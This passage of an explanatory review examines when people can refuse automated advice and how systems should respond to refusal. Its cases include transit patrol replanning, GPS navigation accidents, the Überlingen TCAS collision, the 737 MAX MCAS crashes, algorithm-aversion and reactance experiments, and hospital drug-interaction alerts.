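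Suppose a line has three stations, A, B and C. An officer works from 9:00 to 10:00 in steps of twenty minutes. In each step, she either checks tickets at her station or rides to the next station and checks tickets on the train. Her plan is to ride from A to B at 9:00, ride on to C at 9:20 and check tickets at C from 9:40. If an arrest keeps her at A until 9:20, the plan is no use to her, because its next step is a train that leaves from B. A policy covers all nine combinations of station and time:

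| Station | 9:00 | 9:20 | 9:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ride to B | Ride to B | Check at A |
| B | Ride to C | Ride to C | Check at B |
| C | Ride to B | Check at C | Check at C |

If nothing goes wrong, the policy produces the same patrol as the plan. If the arrest keeps her at A, she rides to B at 9:20 and checks tickets there from 9:40. If she reaches B on time but then has to help a lost child, she will also be at B at 9:40, so the same entry applies.

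The policy depends only on her location and the time, so it works equally well if she stayed at A because she disagreed with the plan. But it also doesn't account for her reasons, so it would still send her to B if she had stayed because she noticed many people without tickets at A.

Delle Fave and colleagues compute the policy using a Markov decision process, the model of sequential decisions described in the previous section. Each action has an intended result and some chance of a delay. The number of ways a shift could unfold grows far too fast to list them all. The calculation instead uses w(s, a), the probability that a team reaches state s and takes action a there. The total probability of entering a state must equal the total probability of leaving it. The policy follows from the best solution:

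probability of choosing a in state s = w(s, a) ÷ (sum of w(s, a′) over every action a′ available in s)

Suppose the best solution has a team at B at 9:20 on 40% of all shifts, riding on to C on 30% and staying at B on 10%. A team that finds itself at B at 9:20 should then ride to C with probability 0.75. The researchers can make these random choices before the shift and load the results onto a phone. The officer then sees one action for each state, but passengers cannot predict what she will do.

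Simulations give an idea of how much replanning helps. The simulated passengers pay the $1.50 fare only if the expected fine is at least as high, so with a $100 fine they pay if the chance of a check is at least 1.5%. In one set of simulations, six teams patrolled the Red Line for three hours, and each delay lasted ten minutes. Delle Fave and colleagues compared the policy with fixed schedules under two simple rules for delayed teams. One rule sent the team back to base, and the other had it choose its next actions at random.

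As the chance of a delay at each check rose from zero to 25%, revenue fell by 75.4% if teams returned to base, by 37.0% if they continued at random and by 3.6% if they followed the policy. Returning to base is close to what happens when users can only comply or leave. Continuing at random avoided about half of that loss, and good new advice from the policy avoided most of the rest.

Even a 5% chance of delay raised the fare evasion rate from 11.2% to 74.3% when teams returned to base and to 43.9% when they continued at random, but the rate barely changed under the policy. The increases are probably so large partly because the simulated passengers know exactly how often officers check tickets and stop paying as soon as evasion becomes cheaper.

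In July and August 2013, Delle Fave and colleagues tested the system on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays. Each day, two officers patrolled for up to two hours using a smartphone app that displayed their schedule. If they were delayed or disliked the next action, they could enter their location and get a new schedule from there. Refusing was slightly inconvenient, because officers on a train had to get off at the next station before requesting an update.

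The field test compared optimised schedules with random ones, and officers could update both kinds. It did not include fixed schedules because the sheriff's department could not accept failures in real service and recommended against testing them further. The officers did not know which kind of schedule they were using. Delays led them to request 34 updates in 27 hours of patrol, or about one every 48 minutes, and the rate was almost identical for the two kinds. Interruptions were therefore common enough that the ability to replan mattered in practice.

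When the officers thought an action was a poor use of their time, they also picked a more promising place and requested a new schedule from there. They did this once on eight of the ten days with random schedules, but never in eleven days with optimised ones. They also caught more fare evaders with the optimised schedules, an improvement that Delle Fave and colleagues report as statistically significant.

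These officers were using optional advice in the strong sense. They never rejected a second recommendation on the same day, which suggests that they found the new advice at least tolerable. They also seem to have judged the schedules well, since they rejected only random ones without knowing which kind they had. But the test was small, and the sheriff's department had assigned the officers to it, so their continued use of the app is weak evidence that a right to refuse keeps people using a system they could abandon.

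### Drivers who followed bad advice

The patrollers and the transit officers had information about their surroundings that the software lacked. A driver in unfamiliar country may have less information than her navigation app and follow it into danger, even though she is free to refuse. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected news reports of 158 serious incidents in which navigation devices or map apps played a part. Fifty-two people died in about 45 of these incidents. The incidents included 90 crashes and another 31 cases in which people or their vehicles got stuck or stranded.

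A British couple and their children spent four days stranded on an unsealed road in Australia after torrential rain turned it to mud. They had thought their device was suggesting a useful shortcut. A medical student from Quebec followed her device onto a logging road and spent three days stuck in the snow.

Many of the incidents, like the failures of the first PAWS, happened because the map included the road but lacked important facts about it. Missing or incorrect details of this kind played a part in 64 incidents, including 30 that involved a physical feature such as the road's surface or width and 17 that involved the clearance height. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies have been adding roads faster than they add the information drivers need to use them safely.

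The drivers could have refused the advice, but many were poorly placed to judge it. Of the incidents where reports made clear whether the driver was local, 78% involved someone from outside the area. One woman who drove into a swamp said she did not know the area and had assumed the road was fine.

The timing of a refusal also matters. With replanning, a user loses little by refusing, but only while she can still act on the new advice. Strandings were especially common on dirt roads and in severe weather. A driver who refuses to turn onto a dirt road may lose a few minutes. If she goes ahead and gets stuck in mud, she can't follow a new route, however quickly the app computes it.

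Earlier studies of everyday driving had found that navigation devices often failed to adapt when drivers left the route on purpose. Lin and colleagues found no incident in their collection caused by this problem. Poor replanning may still cause harm that newspapers have little reason to report, such as when a driver ignores her device, struggles with its next instructions and gets home late. Newspapers also don't report on drivers who refuse a dangerous route and arrive safely, so the collection cannot show how often people refuse correctly. News reports may also overrepresent fatal incidents, and 97% of these came from five English-speaking countries.

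Giving drivers more routes to choose from does not necessarily make them safer. Drivers have complained of too little choice in everyday use, but some of the drivers in the news reports had a choice of routes, at least one of which was dangerous. A Canadian couple chose their device's "shortest path" option, which took them along a poorly maintained road in rural Nevada. They were stranded there for 49 days, and the husband died. Lin and colleagues argue that devices should warn drivers when a route may lead through unsafe territory.

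They also recommend that devices consider the weather and the type of vehicle, to avoid sending an ordinary car down a dirt road after heavy rain. Drivers far from home could get an "easiest" route that favours main roads and avoids complicated junctions. Navigation software usually displays a car on the nearest mapped road even when its measured position is slightly off that road, which can hide a real mistake. If the mismatch lasts for some time, Lin and colleagues suggest, the device should ask the driver to look around and confirm that she is on a legal road. In three of the incidents, drivers had ended up on railway tracks that ran alongside a road.

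## Accident reports: how cockpit systems respond when pilots do not comply

Most large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defence against mid-air collisions. It works independently of air traffic control, and the pilots carry out its advice by hand. Two aircraft on a collision course may have half a minute to avoid each other, whereas a driver who refuses a turn usually has minutes to follow a new route. A crew that refuses the advice also puts the other crew at risk.

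On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS units collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from voice and flight recorders, radar data and the memory of one TCAS computer.

### Two crews, two instructions

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to track each aircraft and recalculates the time until closest approach every second. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic alert when 48 seconds remain, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".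 The first advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS can then increase the rate to 2,500.

A Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were both flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. TCAS avoids advice that would make two aircraft cross each other's altitude, so it advised the Boeing, which was some 50 feet lower, to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Seven seconds earlier, a controller in Zurich had begun telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. He was working alone at two screens and had noticed the conflict about a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly apart.

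| Seconds from the first advisories | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| −7 | | Controller orders a descent |
| 0 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot starts down |
| +7 | | Controller repeats the order |
| +14 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| +28 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| +36 | Collision | Collision |

The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and descended as advised. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. TCAS then repeated its advice more urgently, with "increase climb", and the copilot spoke up again, but the crew kept descending.

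The BFU found the decision understandable from the captain's point of view. The controller's order came first and mentioned the other traffic, and the crew had already begun to obey it. They had studied TCAS in a classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. The captain may not have known that the other crew would receive the opposite instruction. The investigators assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

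### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

Both aircraft carried version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse an advisory during an encounter. If the Tupolev was going to descend whatever TCAS advised, the obvious remedy was to send the Boeing up. Version 7 allowed this only under four conditions:

- The reversed advice had to promise more vertical distance at the closest approach than the original advice, and more than 100 feet.
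- The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction. Here, the Tupolev would have had to be that far below the Boeing.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds had to remain before the calculated collision.

The situation never met these conditions. The two aircraft were descending almost side by side, and 28 seconds after the first advisories they were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude. Each unit therefore kept its original direction and only issued an advisory to climb or descend faster. When the Boeing's crew followed "increase descent", they narrowed the vertical gap, because the advisory was still based on the assumption that the other aircraft would climb.

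The designers set the conditions because frequent reversals would make pilots trust TCAS less, and because a crew that refuses at first may change its mind. Six seconds after the climb advisory, the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped steepening. Three seconds later, after the controller had begun repeating his order, the pilot pushed forward again. If TCAS had reversed at the first sign of disobedience, it might have sent the Boeing up just as the Tupolev started to climb.

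### Ignoring advice and doing the opposite

A crew can refuse a resolution advisory by flying on as before or by manoeuvring the other way. The difference mattered at Überlingen, where the Boeing lost about 1,100 feet between the first advisory and the collision. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both TCAS and the controller and stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet beneath them, even without the stronger second advisory.

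Some of the rules in force already reflected this. Germany's aeronautical handbook let pilots decline an advisory if they could see the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to change path, but warned them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Other documents were vaguer. The Tupolev's own manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, yet described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. International procedures preserved pilots' "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict.

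The BFU objected to giving pilots this freedom. It accepted that they should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". It even criticised a German regulation for calling an advisory a "recommendation". The evidence from that night supports the claim that the pilots had no better information. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing but could not judge its height or distance in the dark, with the aircraft closing at about 710 knots. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them. The controller then told them the traffic was on their right when it was on their left.

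The investigators recommended that pilots follow every advisory, even if a controller orders otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they never manoeuvre against one. There is a strong case for keeping the right to refuse this narrow. A pilot who manoeuvres against a resolution advisory invalidates the advice that another crew is following at that moment, whereas no one else needs to predict the route of a patroller who walks around a lake.

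### Advice that takes a refusal into account

Training and clearer rules can reduce refusals but cannot rule them out, so engineers also changed the reversal logic. Besides Überlingen, European monitoring found a number of encounters in which version 7.0 failed to reverse its advisories while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. This can happen when one crew does not follow its advisory, or when an aircraft without TCAS follows a controller's instruction.

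*TCAS RA Reversal* explains that when two aircraft both have TCAS, version 7.1 checks whether each is complying. This addresses what the Flight Safety Foundation calls a "vertical chase", in which one aircraft's manoeuvre defeats the advice given to the other. In an encounter like Überlingen, the new logic can advise the complying crew to climb and change the other crew's advisory to the descent they are already flying. Like the metro patrol policy that gave officers an action for wherever they found themselves, it bases its advice on what the user has done, regardless of why they refused.

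A reversal can still go wrong if it comes at a bad moment. *SIR Final Report* (2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes work on a revised rule after an earlier proposal was expected to improve only about half of one group of problem cases. The earlier proposal also banned reversals likely to make the aircraft cross altitudes twice. The engineers therefore had to make TCAS reverse more readily in a vertical chase while keeping it from reversing in encounters where a second change of direction would add danger.

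Version 7.1 also addresses pilots who fail to comply by mistake. Many had responded to "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, when the advisory required them to reduce their vertical speed. According to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, "level off, level off" replaced that wording to make the required action clearer. TCAS cannot distinguish a misunderstanding from a refusal by the aircraft's movement alone. Its reversal logic can respond to both in the same way, but only clearer wording prevents the misunderstanding.

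Advice that changes also creates difficulty for people who do not receive it. The Zurich controller did not know that TCAS had advised the Tupolev to climb, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report of their descent. The BFU therefore recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically. *TCAS RA Reversal* warns that TCAS may have reversed an advisory by the time it appears on the controller's screen.

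### MCAS: an action that came back

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that moved a control surface itself. Boeing fitted the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up when it was already high. In its original form, MCAS worked as follows:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.
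2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail for up to about ten seconds, which pushed the nose down. Setting the stabiliser in this way is called trimming.
3. The pilots could interrupt the movement and trim the nose back up with switches on the control wheel.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again if the reading was still too high.

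On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, one vane read about 21 degrees too high. The crew trimmed against MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, other pilots had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, but they cut off power to the stabiliser's electric trim, trimmed with a hand wheel and landed safely. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also cut off the power, but at high speed they could not turn the wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

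The crews could refuse each action and MCAS remained available afterwards, so it had optionality in the literal sense. But its next intervention did not fit the situation, because MCAS kept relying on the same false reading. The five-second pause resembles the temporary interruption that Herrmann proposes for truck brakes, after which the system resumes with its earlier settings. Resuming that way was dangerous with a broken sensor, and disengaging the electric trim was the better choice if the crew did it early enough.

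### Two meanings of "optional"

Floridi and colleagues argue that designers might have helped to prevent the 737 MAX crashes by treating users as equal partners. They write that the pilots apparently struggled to reverse a software malfunction caused by faulty sensors, partly because they lacked "optional safety features" that Boeing sold separately.

Those features were an angle-of-attack display and a light warning that the two sensors disagreed. The airline decided whether to include them when it bought the aircraft, and a pilot could not add them in flight. They would not have given her a new way to refuse the nose-down trim, but the warning could have helped a crew recognise it as a mistake.

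"Malfunction" is also a misleading word for what MCAS did. The sensor was faulty, but the software responded to its reading as Boeing had designed it to. It needed a different rule about when to act again, not a repair. The case better supports the argument about consulting users. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so before the first crash crews had little chance of understanding why the trim kept moving, let alone of questioning the design.

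### Repeating advice and repeating an action

A repeated TCAS advisory changes the aircraft's course only if a pilot acts, so a distracted crew can refuse it by doing nothing. MCAS changed the aircraft's course each time it repeated its action unless a pilot intervened, and whatever the crew failed to cancel carried over into the next round. If a pilot fully cancels each nose-down movement with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of fully cancelling all twenty is only about 36%.

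Repeated advice can still do harm. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew trusted the advice "Increase descent" and followed it, which brought them closer to the Tupolev. But a person has to carry out the advice, which leaves one more chance to catch a mistake. A system that repeats an action rather than advice should therefore meet a stricter standard before it resumes.

The two cases also differ in whether the pilots were right to refuse. The Tupolev's crew were wrong to refuse TCAS, which had accurate data, but the 737 MAX pilots were right to resist MCAS because its data was false. Software would repeat the 737 MAX failure if it always treated a refusal as the user's mistake, but always giving way to the user would mean withdrawing good collision advice from a confused crew. It can do better by changing the plan to fit what the user is doing, as TCAS 7.1 does, and by checking its own input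 against another source.

When a crew refuses a system's action, that is evidence that the system's input may be wrong. Suppose one MCAS activation in a hundred comes from a bad sensor, and crews oppose nine in ten false activations but only one in ten correct ones. After one refusal, the chance of a bad sensor rises from 1% to about 8%. After three, it is about 88% if the refusals are independent. The real figure would be lower, because a crew that has misjudged the situation once may well do so again, but more than twenty refusals in a few minutes should still have counted as evidence of a bad sensor.

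Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in 2020, follows this reasoning fairly closely. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

### The flights that nobody investigates

Because accident investigators start with a flight that ended badly, they can often establish why a system repeated an instruction or an action, but not how often the same design prevented harm. The Überlingen investigation gives no count of the crews who followed TCAS and passed safely, or who ignored it without consequence. The Lion Air flight the day before the crash would probably have drawn little attention if the next crew had also landed.

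Simulation can supply some of the missing comparisons. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested the revised TCAS logic on more than eight million simulated encounters between two aircraft, based on tracks recorded in US airspace. The researchers examined cases in which one pilot ignores the advisory and checked whether the new reversals would harm crews who both comply. Accident reports could show such harm only after two compliant crews had collided. But researchers have to decide in advance how a simulated pilot refuses, and the Tupolev's crew would be harder to model because they began to descend, hesitated, and then descended faster.

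## Laboratory experiments: control over an algorithm and willingness to use it

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can randomly assign people to versions of a system that differ in one respect, such as whether users can change its advice, so any difference in behaviour probably comes from that feature. But the experiments described here are less realistic. Most took less than an hour and offered small payments or course credit. Nobody was in danger, and nobody used a system long enough to tire of it.

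### Permission to change a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm more willingly if they could change its answers.

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. A statistical model had made forecasts from the same facts, and participants learned that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned a bonus of $5 if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for every further 5 percentiles.

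Three groups had to choose at the start between the model's forecasts and their own. Anyone who chose their own never saw the model's.

| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Accept all 20 forecasts unchanged | 32% |
| Overrule up to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People in the first group could only comply or leave. Those in the second could reject one forecast and still use the next, which is close to optionality, and more than twice as many of them chose to use the model. But they chose before seeing any forecasts, so the result shows that the prospect of being able to refuse attracts users, but not whether it keeps them after a refusal.

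In the second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much 816 online participants could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% among those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2. Participants typically used only about half of the adjustment they were allowed.

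A change of 2 percentiles can barely correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues see this as good news for managers, who can get people to use an algorithm by giving up very little control. The result is less encouraging for the principle of optionality, because users can't avoid a bad forecast by moving it 2 percentiles. If nearly useless control attracts about as many people as useful control, high uptake is not evidence that the control is useful.

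In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that being able to adjust forecasts also made participants more willing to use another person's. They offered some participants an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the algorithm's. Permission to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the person's from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

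### After people have seen the mistakes

The third experiment, which tested more directly whether people keep using a model, had 818 participants and two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half of the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Participants then learned their average error and chose whether to use the model alone, their own judgement alone, or the model with adjustments in the second round.

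In every group, more than 80% of participants kept using the model in some form. Of those who had been allowed to change its forecasts in the first round, 30% later chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to. Having had some control over the forecasts seems to have made people more willing to give it up.

This fits the prediction that people who can refuse advice now will accept it later, but there is another possible explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the group with fixed forecasts may have favoured their own judgement because they made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so never found out how badly they would have done. The comparison is also between groups, so it does not show whether the people who changed the most forecasts were the ones who later trusted the model.

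### More users, less accurate forecasts

Participants who could change the model's forecasts freely tended to make them worse. In the first round, when Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the methods at random, their errors were larger than those of people who had to use the model unchanged. In the second round, the average errors were as follows:

- Own judgement alone: 24.5 percentiles
- Model with free changes: 20.3 percentiles
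- Model alone: 18.2 percentiles
- Model with changes of up to 10 percentiles: 17.9 percentiles

The last two do not differ significantly, and people had chosen their methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

As a rough calculation, if 47% of people use a fixed model, as in the second experiment, and the rest rely on themselves, the errors above give an average error of about 21.5 percentiles. If letting people make small changes raises uptake to 70%, the average error falls to 19.9. If letting them make any change raises uptake to 70%, the average error stays at about 21.5, because users make the forecasts worse by enough to cancel the benefit of higher uptake. Allowing any change does better when fewer people would accept the fixed model. In the first experiment only 32% did, and a fourth group, who saw every forecast and could use it as they liked, were more accurate than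 the comply-or-leave group.

These participants had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that larger changes may improve accuracy when people have important information of their own. A tight limit on changes would not have helped the patrollers in Uganda whose route crossed water.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, looked more closely at which forecasts people change. They gave the same task to 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants chose between forecasts from the statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the forecasts unchanged, while the other could change them without limit.

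In the first group, 66% of choices went to the algorithm, and the share was 7 percentage points higher in the second. This difference is much smaller than the effect that Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things. Here, everyone had to take advice from one of the two sources, and permission to change it applied to both, so the experiment measured which adviser people preferred rather than whether they wanted one.

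The freedom to change forecasts again reduced accuracy slightly, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Sele and Chugunova counted a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles off, which was true of about a quarter of them. More worrying than the small loss of accuracy is that participants changed these recommendations less often than the others (60% versus 64%) and, when they did change them, by less (an average of 9.6 percentiles versus 11.3).

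Their discernment was therefore slightly worse than chance. In the simple model described earlier, such users gain from a right to refuse only if the advice does more harm than good. The loss of accuracy was small, perhaps because changing a forecast is less drastic than discarding it. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so they had no chance to learn. Sele and Chugunova deliberately gave none because in many real uses people don't quickly find out whether a prediction was right.

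Participants who could change the forecasts were nevertheless more confident in what they submitted, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not. When asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova discuss the human-oversight rules in the EU's draft AI Act and conclude that having a human monitor every such decision by default may not be desirable.

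People may also fail to use a right to refuse when they need it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support swayed participants' judgements even though the decision remained theirs.

Designers who want more people to follow advice can also make it easier to accept. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) asked 1,589 people whether an app should do this. In one scenario, the app could recommend a long detour to a driver hurrying to the airport. The detour gave her a 90% chance of catching her flight, but only 15% of users would follow it. The app could instead recommend a direct-looking route that 90% would follow, with a 15% chance of success. Users who ignored the recommendation had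 a 1% chance. About 14% of all users would catch their flights under either design.

Participants tended to prefer the advice that worked best for those who followed it, although the strength of this preference varied between driving, investing, running and healthy living. They were answering a hypothetical question about a single piece of advice. Dove and colleagues did not include the option of an app that replans, which could offer the detour first and then the direct route to anyone who refused it.

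### When advice makes people do the opposite

Optional advice is supposed to provoke less reactance, because users who can refuse have less reason to feel pressured. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) ran four experiments on unsolicited advice that contradicts a person's first impression. The participants, university students working through paper booklets, could all ignore the advice.

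In the first experiment, 130 students read about four granola bars. Bar C had the best taste rating and bar A the fewest calories, so either was a reasonable choice, and nearly everyone picked one of the two. When a health and fitness magazine strongly recommended bar C, 71% chose it, compared with 93% when the magazine strongly recommended against it. The same advice from a stranger at a shopping-mall taste test made no significant difference.

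Each group had only about 16 people, and no group chose without advice, so the experiment cannot show how popular bar C would have been without any. Still, students could dismiss the stranger's warning, while the expert's seems to have bothered them enough to push them toward the opposite choice. They also found the decision harder and less satisfying.

The second experiment is the most relevant to optionality. Fitzsimons and Lehmann told some students that they might receive samples of the bar they chose, and others that they might receive a bar picked at random. The backlash appeared when students' choices could affect what they received. After the expert advised against bar C, 95% of the first group chose it, compared with 44% of the second.

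A right to refuse therefore does not remove reactance by itself. Reactance may even require such a right, since advice can threaten a freedom only if people believe they have it. It may depend more on whether the advice sounds like an attempt to take that freedom away. The phrase "strongly recommends against" is forceful, and these students had not asked for advice.

People also differ in how they respond. In the third experiment, Fitzsimons and Lehmann used a questionnaire to divide 119 students into those more and less prone to reactance. The table shows the share who chose bar C.

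| Expert's advice | More prone to reactance | Less prone |
|---|---|---|
| For bar C | 53% | 63% |
| Against bar C | 79% | 36% |

The less reactant students mostly heeded the warning, while the more reactant students defied it. Because the two groups were almost equal in size, about 58% of all students chose bar C whichever advice they read. A designer looking only at the overall figure would conclude that the advice had no effect. Similarly, in the fourth experiment, 92% of the more reactant students chose the most attractive car after a motoring magazine advised against it, compared with about half of the others.

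Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that online shops could track which customers react in this way and adapt their recommendations, or perhaps stop making them. Stopping would avoid the backlash, but a customer who refused one recommendation would then receive no more. Each student in the experiments received only one recommendation, so the results don't show whether a student who went against the magazine's advice about granola bars would have welcomed its next suggestion.

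### Telling people that they may refuse

If forceful wording provokes reactance, reminding people that they are free to refuse might reduce it. Psychologists have tested this by asking passers-by for a small favour, such as change for the bus, and telling some of them that they are free to accept or refuse.

According to Vice's *Get what you want from people*, the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of this technique, with about 22,000 participants, and found it highly effective. A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, covers 52 experiments with 19,528 participants. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.51). By the usual conversion, that would raise the share of people who agree to a request from 30% to about 49%.

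The true effect may be smaller, because only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias. The measured effect was stronger face to face than in other kinds of contact, so a line of text on a screen would probably have less effect than someone speaking in person.

Everyone in these experiments was free to refuse the stranger who asked for bus money, whether or not the stranger said so. The technique therefore shows the effect of telling people about a freedom they already have. The lesson for designers is that an option to refuse may do little to reassure users who do not notice it. But greater compliance benefited the person asking for money, not necessarily the person giving it. Telling users they can refuse could similarly make them more willing to follow bad advice.

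### Settings that change nothing

A control can raise users' agreement with a program's recommendations even if it does not work. Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, asked 168 people to predict the scores of 12 baseball games with the help of a program. Before each game, some participants chose up to five statistics, such as home runs or winning percentage, for the program to emphasise. The others saw settings chosen by an earlier participant with similar views about baseball statistics. The settings had no effect, because Solomon had fixed every recommendation in advance. Eight recommendations gave the exact score, and four named the wrong winner.

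Participants who believed they had customised the program followed its recommendations more often, whether the advice was good or poor. A designer who measured only agreement would count this as a success. Because eight of the twelve recommendations were exactly right, a general tendency to agree might even have improved participants' scores. The same tendency would do harm with a less reliable program, and users would have no more warning than before.

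People may have responded this way because they look for confirmation. Someone who expects the away team to win because of its pitcher may tell the program to emphasise pitching, then treat its prediction of an away win as independent support. Consistent with this, participants agreed more often when a recommendation seemed to match the chosen settings. Solomon's results do not support the more obvious explanation that people thought they had improved the program. Solomon also describes an older experiment by Kotteman and Davis, in which people using a financial forecasting spreadsheet were more confident when they could adjust its inputs, although their decisions were no better.

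Solomon tested the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, so differences between early and late volunteers could have contributed to the result, though a check of their characteristics found none that mattered. Choosing settings beforehand also differs from refusing advice afterwards. Participants in both groups could reject any recommendation, and the sham settings made them less inclined to do so.

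This casts some doubt on the favorable interpretation of the adjustable forecasts. People really could move a forecast by 2 percentiles, but this gave them hardly more power to correct a large error than Solomon's settings did. In both cases, a sense of control made people more willing to rely on software, whether or not they could catch its mistakes. A manufacturer could exploit this by adding a control that has no effect.

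Settings that actually changed a program's suggestions had a similar effect. In another of Solomon's experiments, participants who customised a program that recommended exercise activities agreed with it more often than people who received suggestions of similar quality without customising it. People were also more likely to follow a recommendation, good or bad, if they felt they understood how the program worked. But those who chose their exercises without any program did just as well as those who had one.

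## Hospital trials: warnings with and without an override

Hospitals have tested warnings in randomised trials with real patients, where a wrong refusal can cause serious harm. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs and may display an alert. Doctors see so many alerts that they dismiss most. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where alerts interrupted hospital staff 53,106 times a month. These alerts took about 71 hours of staff time, just under five seconds each.

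Hospitals can make an alert harder to get past so that doctors take it seriously. The trials in this section tested several ways of doing this, so they mainly concern the burden of refusing. They offer little evidence on whether being able to refuse keeps people using a system, because hospital doctors can rarely stop using the ordering software.

### A nearly hard stop

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led a trial of an alert against prescribing them together, called the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter" in a Penn Medicine press release. Even so, about 300 patients a year at the two trial hospitals received both drugs, and some of them needed both. For example, the antibiotic can prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a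 lung infection that threatens people with HIV.

The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, either to a new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe how the alert worked. If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient who was already taking the other, or ordered both together, a window announced that the software could not process the order. It described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. What the clinician could do next depended on the order:

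- A clinician ordering warfarin could stop the patient's antibiotic, and the software would then process the warfarin order.
- A clinician who urgently needed to prescribe the antibiotic could phone the hospital pharmacy.
- A clinician who wanted the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia could enter that reason on the screen and continue without a call. Clinicians did this only seven times.

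Penn Medicine calls this design a "nearly hard stop" because it blocked the order unless the clinician justified it by a deliberately inconvenient method. Clinicians could phone a pharmacist about either drug, but the message suggested a call only to those ordering the antibiotic. Clinicians who were trying to add warfarin because they believed a patient needed both drugs read only that the antibiotic had to be stopped.

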